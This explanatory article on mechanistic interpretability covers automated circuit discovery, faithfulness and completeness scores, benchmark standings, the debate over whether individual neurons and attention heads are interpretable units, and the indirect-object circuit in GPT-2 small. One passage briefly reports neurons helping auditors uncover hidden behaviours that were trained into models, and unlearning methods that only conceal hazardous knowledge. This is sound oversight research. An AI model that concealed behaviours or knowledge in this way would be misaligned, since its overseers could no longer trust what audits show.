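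Automated methods extend this idea to the whole network. They treat heads and MLP blocks as nodes in a graph, with an edge wherever one node can receive another's output through the residual stream. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) starts with every edge and tests each by replacing its signal with the value from the corrupted prompt. If the model's output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently and continues with the remaining graph. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used this method on Pythia-1.4b, whose graph has 80,581 edges, and kept 2.6% of them. They measured change by KL divergence, which compares whole probability distributions over the next token. Their threshold was about 0.0006, but the small changes accumulated, and the final circuit's output had a KL divergence of 0.50 from the full model's. ACDC is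 also slow. Extracting the study's 75 circuits from five models took about 736 GPU-hours.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the gradient shortcut to connections (edges), estimating the effect of every edge at once and keeping the highest-scoring ones. EAP-IG adds integrated gradients. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit that includes many of these methods, recommends EAP-IG as the default. Bayat Makou and colleagues preferred ACDC for a task in which models had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. At the same circuit size, EAP-IG recovered 2–15% of the accuracy of models larger than Pythia-160m, compared with 79–99% for ACDC. They note that ranking edges independently can select edges that don't form a working path from input to output.

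Edge pruning finds a circuit by training. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts a value for each edge, or connection between parts of the model. This value sets how much of the original signal passes through and how much of the corrupted signal replaces it. A penalty pushes the training to shut off as many edges as possible. Such methods can be unstable and usually need a separate run for each circuit size. *Matryoshka attribution* introduces a method of the same name that drops the penalty. It picks a random circuit size at each training step and adjusts the values so that they add up to that size. The result is a single ranking of either parts or connections, from which researchers can take a circuit of any size.

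### Testing the set

A ranking of individual parts doesn't guarantee that the top parts work as a set. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of corrupting several parts together is the sum of their separate effects plus an interaction for every pair, every group of three and so on. With 26 parts, there are over 67 million possible interactions. In GPT-2 small, corrupting all 144 attention heads harmed performance on one task less than corrupting only the 26 heads that earlier research had assigned to that task.

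Backup parts can hide a unit's contribution by taking over when it is removed. A standard example in philosophy has Suzy and Billy both throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have if she hadn't thrown, so removing her throw seems to make no difference. It does make a difference if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits. *Slaying the Hydra* applies this idea to networks, altering sets of heads while sometimes pinning later heads to their original values so that they cannot compensate. Pinning all eligible heads made the method's circuits more specific to their tasks in Qwen3-1.7B, but worse on every measure in GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B. Altering whole sets of heads, and shrinking the sets as training proceeded, helped in all three models.

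Once researchers have a candidate circuit C, they ablate everything outside it and ask how much of the behaviour survives. Then they do the reverse. Arora and colleagues score the two tests as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

completeness = (m(rest) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Here m(M) is the full model's average score, m(C) the score with only the circuit intact, m(rest) the score with only the circuit ablated, and m(∅) the score with everything ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it can produce the behaviour. Suppose the full model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model −1.0, the circuit 3.5 and the rest of the model 0.5. Faithfulness is then 4.5/5.0 = 0.9 and completeness is 1.5/5.0 = 0.3. The circuit alone can produce most of the behaviour, but the rest of the model can still produce some of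 it, perhaps because the search missed a backup component.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1, because some parts of a model lower the correct answer's score, and a circuit that leaves them out will give that answer a higher score than the full model does. Averages can hide failures on individual prompts, since a circuit that exceeds 1 on half of them and fails on the rest can average near 1.

The result also depends on whether researchers keep whole parts of the circuit or only the selected connections. Suppose head A sends information to B, C and D, and the search selected only the connection from A to B. C and D also receive A's clean signal if researchers keep the whole head, but they receive the corrupted signal if researchers keep only the selected connection. Keeping whole parts therefore includes connections that the search rejected, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can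 greatly inflate a circuit's apparent accuracy. To support a claim about particular connections, researchers need to run the test with only those connections kept.

### Standings on a shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests circuit-finding methods on the same models and tasks. It uses four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and its tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). Entrants upload circuits or rankings, and the organisers test them on private data at circuit sizes from 0.1% to 50% of the network.

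The main score, CPR, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. A second score, CMD, is the area between that curve and 1, so 0 is best. Arad and colleagues suggest CPR for finding parts that help the model do a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on it, including any tendency towards wrong answers. Among the 2025 entries, those that combined several methods did especially well on CPR. One team improved its circuits' CMD by rescoring edges on repeated samples of the data and dropping those whose effect changed sign. The replacement value also mattered. On one GPT-2 task, EAP had a CMD of 0.29 when it used averages and 0.03 when it used values from paired prompts, which the benchmark also uses for evaluation.

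In September 2026, the version of Matryoshka Attribution that ranks connections led the official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that behaved exactly like the full model at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 does not mean the circuit copies the model unusually well. *Matryoshka attribution* identifies two flaws in CPR. Faithfulness far above 1 at some sizes can hide poor results at others, and CPR gives most weight to large circuits. About half of the score comes from circuits containing 50% to 100% of the network, where even a random ranking eventually succeeds.

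*Slaying the Hydra* introduced a competing method, JuntaLearner, in October 2026 and compared it with Matryoshka Attribution's published circuits on the benchmark's public test data. Matryoshka Attribution again had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model. On 1 − CMD, which penalises overshooting, JuntaLearner scored 9.1 out of a possible 12 over twelve combinations of model and task, while Matryoshka Attribution scored 1.0. But Matryoshka Attribution recovered the behaviour with smaller circuits on average, so it did better on a faithfulness score that gives more weight to small sizes and no credit for overshooting.

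A separate comparison tested only attention heads, in three models on five tasks. It added a removal test, which measures how much of the behaviour disappears when researchers corrupt the circuit (in effect, 1 minus completeness). It also added a specificity score, which subtracts the average harm the same removal does to other tasks. All the scores in the table favour small circuits, and 1 is the best possible score.

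| Method | Removal | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of each head | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

For exact patching and the two EAP methods, these figures come from ranking heads from most helpful to most harmful. Ranking them by the absolute size of their effect gave lower scores. Exact patching, the simplest method here, did about as well as the newest one. Much of the recent progress on heads has therefore been in getting similar results faster on large models. JuntaLearner took 14–16 minutes on the Llama task, while exact patching took 97 minutes.

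The specificity column is the most direct test of whether a located part is a unit. In Qwen3-1.7B, EAP-IG matched the best methods on removal for four of the five tasks, but its specificity was negative on three, meaning that the removals hurt other tasks more than the intended one. EAP-IG had repeatedly selected heads that the model uses for many purposes, which faithfulness scores would not have revealed.

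### Interpreting the parts

To explain a part they have located, researchers examine which inputs activate it, where it takes information from, and which later parts use its output. They then propose an operation that it performs and test the proposal with a new intervention. For example, if a head carries the subject's number in a plural sentence, replacing its value with one from another plural sentence should leave the verb unchanged, while a value from a singular sentence should change it. Mueller and colleagues call success on such predictions counterfactual faithfulness, which researchers usually measure with interchange interventions.

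MIB has a second track for this step, in which entrants submit a location and a transformation that is supposed to isolate a variable there. The 2025 gains came partly from nonlinear transformations. Sutter and colleagues showed that the high scores of such transformations may have little to do with the network itself.

### A checklist of controls

A claim to have located a unit is more convincing if the researchers have done the following.

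- **Compare with chance.** Random sets of the same size show how much of the score comes simply from keeping or removing that many parts.
- **Patch in both directions**, and report both results. A large gap points to backups or to parts that work only in combination.
- **Change the replacement value and the prompt pairs.** An effect that appears only under zero ablation may reflect the loss of a constant, and one that appears with only one kind of pair may be narrower than it looks.
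- **Check gradient estimates** by patching the highest-scoring parts exactly, along with some low-scoring ones that the estimate could have missed.
- **Remove the circuit as well as isolating it**, then test the model on unrelated tasks.
- **Keep only the selected connections** if the claim is about connections, and show results over a range of circuit sizes.
- **Use new data for the final test.** MIB's private set for one task contains names that appear nowhere in the public data.
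- **Repeat the search on fresh samples.** Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges that most runs select. If two conditions produce different-looking circuits, each circuit should also be run on the other condition before anyone concludes that the model uses two mechanisms.
- **Try the method where the answer is known.** Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers either to copy an answer from the prompt or to recall a memorised one, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components in six of the models, and the circuit search then detected the difference in those six.

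## Are individual neurons the units?

Researchers first tried to interpret deep networks one neuron at a time, and the early results from image models were encouraging. *Curve Detectors* points out that figures published in 2013 already hinted at neurons that detect curved lines, and other papers reported detectors for eyes, heads and cars. Network Dissection, a project at MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, followed such detectors through training. Units that began by detecting simple patterns, or concepts such as "road", came to detect more complex things such as cars. One "dog" detector became a "waterfall" detector when the researchers retrained the network on a new problem.

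A well-known counterexample is neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier. It responds strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made it a standard example, and also showed a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. Superposition seemed to explain both findings. If so, features that share a neuron may have nothing in common except that they rarely occur together, and studying neurons one by one won't work.

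*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* provided similar evidence by comparing neurons in AlexNet, another early image classifier, with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The top components accounted for more of the network's function than the top neurons did, and people in a user study found the components easier to interpret.

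Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata describes two results from 2023. Anthropic's researchers scored neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI generated descriptions of neurons automatically and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Much of the field then moved to sparse autoencoders.

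### A second look at the image models

Cammarata's essay, published in October 2026, argues that he and his colleagues had misread their own evidence. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. He now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in the work while OpenAI was discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it.

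The technology journalist 高 (2026) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that Cammarata's team concluded that InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, jets of flame, car fronts and the spray from a fireboat all activate it, while round objects suppress it. Researchers had studied such neurons by computing an artificial image that activates them as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training photographs include many cats and dogs, so these images often contained stray whiskers and fur. Cammarata's team kept the artificial images closer to the activations that real photographs produce, and also looked for whatever suppressed the neuron most.

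According to the same account, the "dog" neurons that seemed to hide a car feature turned out to detect objects that face the camera and have matching left and right sides, as both dogs and cars often do. Cammarata adds that no later neuron uses the combination of dog neurons that had supposedly stored the car feature, and that he knows of no other published circuit of that kind.

A comment on the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* anticipated this kind of mistake. In its example, someone who lacks the concept of entropy studies a unit that tracks it. The unit's activation rises when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix, so the observer calls it polysemantic. It is just as easy to mistake a polysemantic neuron for one with a single meaning, because someone who looks hard enough can usually find a property that two sets of pictures share. "V shape"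 is a better explanation than "cats and cars" only if it also predicts the neuron's response to pictures that weren't used to come up with it.

Cammarata's retraining experiments are harder to dismiss. He attributes much of the difficulty of interpreting neurons in InceptionV1's late layers to flaws in its architecture. When he added later design improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, neurons covered broader concepts rather than unrelated ones, so that a single car neuron replaced several neurons for specific kinds of car. These are his own judgements of what is easy to interpret, but he has made the model available for others to browse.

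高 also reports cutting an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. If the network had used superposition, the 10 neurons should have mixed unrelated features. Instead, all 10 were interpretable, and one had merged ten detectors for curves at different angles. This test is less severe than it sounds, because superposition appeared in the toy models described earlier when features were rare, and curves are in nearly every photograph. The smaller versions of the whole model are a better test, because their last layers deal with specific objects, which are rare enough that superposition should occur.

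### What a gated neuron computes

Most of the recent evidence concerns language models with gated MLPs. A neuron in such a block has three sets of weights, which we can call g (gate), u (input) and w (output). For a stream vector h, it computes

activation = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h),

and the block adds activation × w to the residual stream. The function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is a smooth relative of ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The first factor therefore works as a gate, and the second determines the sign of the activation and scales its size.

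If the gate reading g · h is 3 and the input reading u · h is 2, the activation is SiLU(3) × 2 ≈ 2.86 × 2 ≈ 5.7. If the input reading is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron adds the same vector with its sign reversed. If the gate reading is −3 and the input reading is 2, the gate is nearly closed. SiLU(−3) is about −0.14, so the activation is only about −0.28.

One neuron can only add a multiple of w, whatever the text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore compare a neuron to a steering vector, a vector that researchers add to the stream to change a model's behaviour. For a neuron, the context determines how much of w the model adds.

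Because the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, one neuron is almost two detectors. When the gate is wide open, SiLU(g · h) is close to g · h, and the activation is close to a plain product of the two readings. Any product xy equals ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, which gives

activation ≈ ¼ [((u + g) · h)² − ((u − g) · h)²].

With the gate open, the activation is strongly positive when h has a large positive component along u + g, and strongly negative when h has a large positive component along g − u. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) treats these two vectors as the neuron's effective input directions. Researchers call the two signs of the activation the neuron's poles, and often describe each pole separately because the texts that produce positive activations may have nothing in common with those that produce negative ones.

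### How many neurons a behaviour needs

If neurons were a poor way to divide a model, even a simple behaviour should involve an enormous number of them. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier comparisons had measured the MLP block after the output projection, where the values are coordinates of the residual stream. They measured the neurons, before the projection, and this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They attribute the difference to the neurons' privileged basis, which the output coordinates lack. A difference is also expected because one active neuron adds something to nearly every output coordinate, so preserving its contribution means preserving a great many coordinates.

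The sentences came from four templates, some with a distracting second noun, as in "The athlete that the managers like". For each template, the researchers selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested the circuit on 40 others. With the RelP method, about 200 neurons, out of about 459,000 at each token position, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

A circuit made of sparse autoencoder features was no smaller than one made of neurons. The autoencoders had a slight advantage when the researchers chose the circuit's parts with integrated gradients, but not when they used RelP. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported this conclusion. Neurons also leave nothing out, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly. The researchers let the autoencoder circuits include the leftover error, which nobody can interpret.

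The circuit has only 200 neurons partly because the task is narrow. The two sentences in each pair differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and mean ablation sets every neuron outside the circuit to its average value. Those neurons can still supply everything the sentences have in common, such as the expectation that a verb comes next. The 200 neurons distinguish "are" from "is", and many more take part in producing a verb at all. The connections were less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the best method needed roughly 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

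Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted these by hand into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting just one neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. A single neuron can evidently have a large and intelligible effect. But Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons because they already looked meaningful, and the other 234 belonged to the circuit too. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has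 too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested neurons against transcoders, which are wider layers trained to imitate an MLP block with few units active. Keeping only the strongest neurons (about 50 worked well) preserved the model's next-token probabilities better than the transcoders did. The transcoders came closer to the block's actual output vectors, which suggests that much of the output lost by dropping the weaker neurons had little influence on the prediction. Neurons also matched or beat learned dictionaries at recognising a concept from a few units, but did worse on fine-grained concepts such as particular pairs of adjacent tokens.

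All of these experiments involve narrow tasks or comparisons between methods. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) asked how many neurons a model needs for text in general. In every forward pass of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, they removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the selected experts, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. For a model with a loss of 2.0, a 2.9% rise would mean that the probability of the correct token typically fell by about 6% in relative terms.

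*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran the test on 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, to see whether this holds elsewhere. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep at each token for loss to rise by at most 2.9%. In all four families of dense models (those without separate experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons needed still rose, because larger models have many more of them.

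| Model family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of this increase may come from the test itself, because larger models usually have a lower loss, and 2.9% of a lower loss is a stricter limit. That is unlikely to account for a twentyfold rise, though.

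inneratom-ai also noticed that Tigges and colleagues had left one part of their model alone. Besides the experts that it selects for each token, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that always runs. Counting the shared expert's neurons, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons, where the original figure was 7.8%. A ranking of all the neurons together brought the requirement down to 12%.

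Weak activations can have disproportionately large effects. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* examines cases where the input to a nonlinearity such as SiLU is negative, so the output is close to zero. Setting only these negative values to zero in a small set of neurons badly damaged performance on two grammar tests. Doing the same to many more neurons elsewhere left grammar largely intact but did more harm on tests of other abilities. An average over ordinary text can easily hide the loss of one ability. Tigges and colleagues treat "double-negative" activations separately and use them to restore reasoning in the sparsified model.

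So neurons are sparse, in the sense that a minority of them accounts for most of the computation at any token. That minority is a few hundred neurons for a grammatical contrast, but hundreds of thousands for everything a large model predicts from a passage, which is far too many to examine by hand.

### Predicting a neuron from its description

Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to study neurons and write a short description of each. They then tested what another model could do with the descriptions.

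First, the model had to say whether a neuron would fire (reach a strong activation) anywhere in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That comparison is easy for many neurons. Someone who knows only that a neuron responds to Colorado can tell a passage about Denver from a random recipe, but might not know whether the neuron also fires on Utah. Random passages seldom contain the cases that would prove a description wrong, as Zhang and Wang's example of Socrates and Los Angeles showed.

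In a more demanding test, the model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation token by token. The researchers then measured how much of the damage from ablating the neuron the simulated values could undo. In the range of strong activations, the simulated values undid 73% of the restorable damage. For example, if ablating a neuron lowers a model's score by 10 points, and at most 8 of them can be restored, the simulated values would restore about 5.8. That is a good result for a few words of English standing in for thousands of weights, though more than a quarter of the restorable damage remained.

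Finally, the model wrote texts to activate the neurons, and they fired more strongly on these texts than on anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This would be very unlikely if the descriptions of the neurons were vague or only accidentally correct.

An older finding seems to contradict this. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, by Oikarinen and Weng, found that a neuron's very highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect. The inputs that cause lower activations are often quite different, and one cannot reliably predict them from the inputs that cause the highest activations. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe each neuron as a weighted combination of concepts. Tigges and colleagues, by contrast, say that neurons have most of their effect at strong activations.

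The two teams may mean different things by "strong". Tigges and colleagues use it for activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, each of those tails contains 300 million tokens, while a researcher who looks at a neuron's top 20 examples sees only the most extreme cases. Most of the neuron's influence could come from tokens that are in the tails but outside the top 20. If so, it was a mistake to name neurons after their top few examples, and this may partly explain the low scores of 2023.

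The choice of texts in the corpus also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people want to interpret models largely to anticipate behaviour not yet seen. A description that works on familiar documents may fail on the inputs that matter most. The post suggests testing with invented patterns that the model must learn within the prompt, strings of nonsense, "glitch" tokens that make models behave oddly, system prompts and jailbreaks. Such tests could show whether a neuron that looks simple on ordinary text keeps the same role during an attack.

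Shone and Dunlap give some evidence from practical use. They selected neurons in open models by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, without training anything. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training, and helped to show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it.

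It is fair to conclude that many neurons can be described usefully, at least when they are strongly active and the text is a familiar kind. The 2023 figures are no longer good evidence that neuron descriptions are nearly worthless.

### Jobs per neuron

The claim that attracted the most attention is that each neuron has one job. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of poles have a single main job, though many of these also respond to a few related things. About 7% do two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

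These are percentages of poles, and each neuron has two. If the poles were independent, only about 81% of neurons would have one main job at both, and even then the two jobs might be unrelated. Cammarata also says that the figures depend on the threshold for counting weak activations and on what one regards as a single thing. One neuron responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to sea voyages in general and to steam engines, and whether to count these as one job or three is partly a matter of taste.

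Cammarata thinks it matters more why several things share a neuron. His explanation is what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns during training to detect new things related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic, but each step makes sense.

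This is a real alternative to superposition, because it predicts that the things sharing a neuron will be connected by a chain of similarities. The neuron's activation is still ambiguous, however. Neither a later part of the model nor a researcher can distinguish the letters from the phrase from this activation alone. The explanation may also fit too much, since a long enough chain of associations can join almost any two concepts. The best evidence for it would therefore be a successful prediction of which offshoot a neuron will develop next.

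Tigges and colleagues avoid some of the difficulty by looking at circuits as well as texts. They trace which earlier neurons drove each of a neuron's important activations and which later neurons used the output, then group activations with similar circuits into "modes". Two texts about different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing in both. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. The others had several, but always few enough for the method to separate. One neuron, for instance, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

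A clustering method can reduce almost anything to a few groups, so finding a few modes means little without a comparison. Tigges and colleagues therefore include random directions as baselines. A random direction mixes many neurons in arbitrary proportions, so if neurons are natural units, it should have more modes than a single neuron, or less coherent ones. This control has been important since 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that random combinations of units in image networks looked just as meaningful as the units themselves.

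A neuron can also seem to have several jobs because researchers look at what activates it rather than at what it adds to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, concentrate on the output. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but the tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. An automatic description based on when the neuron fires did not mention the name.

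In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Researchers had worried that the model represents a concept differently from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers.

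A third worry was that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirm that they are, since making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. However, these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This helps researchers understand how the model recalls the fact, but it also means that none of these neurons is where the fact is stored.

The 1% figure does not mean that 99% of neurons respond to only one thing. The "John" neuron is polysemantic by the usual definition, because it responds to seemingly unrelated texts, but it has one job if a neuron's job is defined by what it contributes. Its activity helps predict which name the model is about to produce, but isn't enough on its own to tell whether the model is representing the concept of hacking.

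Results from other researchers are mixed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that neurons' top activations can be as consistent in meaning as those of transcoder features, but that individual neurons are polysemantic over broad ranges of activation. inneratom-ai raised a different problem with mixture-of-experts models. Neurons in the experts look unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the model's router (which selects experts) sends to them. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so the sorting accounts for much of the apparent selectivity. This may not apply to the model Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure, which so far rests on Cammarata's own audits.

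"One neuron, one job" is therefore true only with qualifications. When strongly active, many neurons have one dominant role at each pole, if related functions count as part of that role. There is better evidence for what neurons add than for what activates them, and nobody has shown that most neurons respond to a single concept over their whole range.

This doesn't rule out superposition elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks something like it does occur in the residual stream, where there is much more need for compression. She argues that compressing the neurons in the same way would create too much noise from interference, and that the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. On this view, each side of the dispute has been right about a different part of the network.

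The stream would still complicate reading a model neuron by neuron, since neurons in different layers can affect each other only through it. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) takes the older view that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context, but the problem it studies would remain even if every part were perfectly interpretable. When many parts communicate through a stream with fewer dimensions than there are parts, the weights can imply a strong connection between two parts that are never active together. Such a connection looks like part of a mechanism but does nothing useful, or does harm. A researcher who has identified what two neurons do must still run the model to find out whether one ever affects the other.

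## Do attention heads, layers and experts each do one job?

Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, several hundred times fewer than its neurons. If each head did one job, a person could examine them all. Researchers who mapped the first detailed circuits in language models treated heads as single parts and named many of them.

### The two halves of a head

A head makes two separate calculations. Let x be the stream vector at the position that receives information, and y the vector at a possible source. The head first scores the pair:

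score = xᵀ W_QK y.

The matrix W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. The head scales its scores for all possible sources and converts them into the attention pattern. Researchers say that a head "attends to" a source when that source's share of the pattern is large. The head then adds W_OV y from each source to the receiving position, weighted by that source's share, where W_OV combines the value and output matrices.

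The separation causes errors, which Elhage and colleagues observed in single-layer models. A head copies the same information from "keep" whichever word receives it. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

### Induction heads

Heads in different layers can together do more than a single head can. The best-known combination continues a sequence A B … A with B. For example, when a text that has mentioned "Marie Curie" reaches "Marie" again, it predicts "Curie". It works in three steps.

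1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At B, it adds the information that the preceding token was A.
2. At the second A, the induction head's query matches keys that carry the information "the preceding token was A". B's position has such a key, so the head attends to B.
3. The head's W_OV copies B, which raises the score of B as the next token.

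The rule doesn't depend on what A and B are, so it works even on random tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines an induction head by its behavior on a repeated random sequence. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise the attended token's score (copying).

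The induction head has a clear job, but it needs the previous-token head to do it. Without that head, nothing at B's position would indicate which token came before B. The mechanism consists of two heads working in sequence, so a one-layer model cannot contain it.

Attention heads also differ in how strongly they act as induction heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) measured how much attention each head in Llama-3-8B gives to the token that prefix matching would select. About 3% of heads scored 0.3 or more, and some reached 0.98.

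Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it receives more text. They studied 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 head ablations. Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

### A circuit of named heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) provides the standard example of heads with distinct roles. It examines how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, finishes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple algorithm can solve this task by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the other.

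They assigned 26 heads to seven classes. The table uses the example sentence.

| Class | Attends from | Attends to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | first "John" | record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | second "John" | first "John" | signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
| Induction heads | second "John" | "went" | supply the same signal by another route |
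| S-inhibition heads | final "to" | second "John" | reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name movers | final "to" | "Mary" | copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | final "to" | "Mary" | lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | final "to" | varies | copy the name if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output with path patching. They took the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names, which have no correct answer. Patching each head's direct path to the output showed that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero) pushed the output towards the right name, while 10.7 and 11.10 pushed it away. They then searched for earlier heads that affect the name movers' queries and found four S-inhibition heads. Tracing the values of those four led to the duplicate-token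 and induction heads, and tracing the induction heads' keys led to the previous-token heads. They found the backup heads only when they removed the name movers and searched again.

They also tested whether the heads do what their names suggest. To check for copying, they passed the vectors of various names through a head's W_OV and counted how often the same name was among the five top-scoring tokens. For the three name movers, it was over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Another experiment changed the information that the duplicate-token and induction heads supply, and found that it is mostly about a name's position in the sentence. Altering the position of the first "John" did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while altering only the name did less than 8% as much.

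GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences, with an average difference of 3.56. The circuit alone kept 87% of that difference. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, a 2026 paper that still uses the task as a test case, reports an accuracy of only 79.7%, probably because it requires the right name to rank above every other token, not just above the other name. If the model relies on detecting repeats, as the explanation holds, mentioning Mary a second time should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" did raise the error rate to 23%, while the rate with an extra mention of John was 0.4%.

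The circuit failed the hardest test of completeness. If it contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should reduce performance equally. This was roughly true for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst cases found sets where the two results differed by up to 3.09, almost the size of the original effect.

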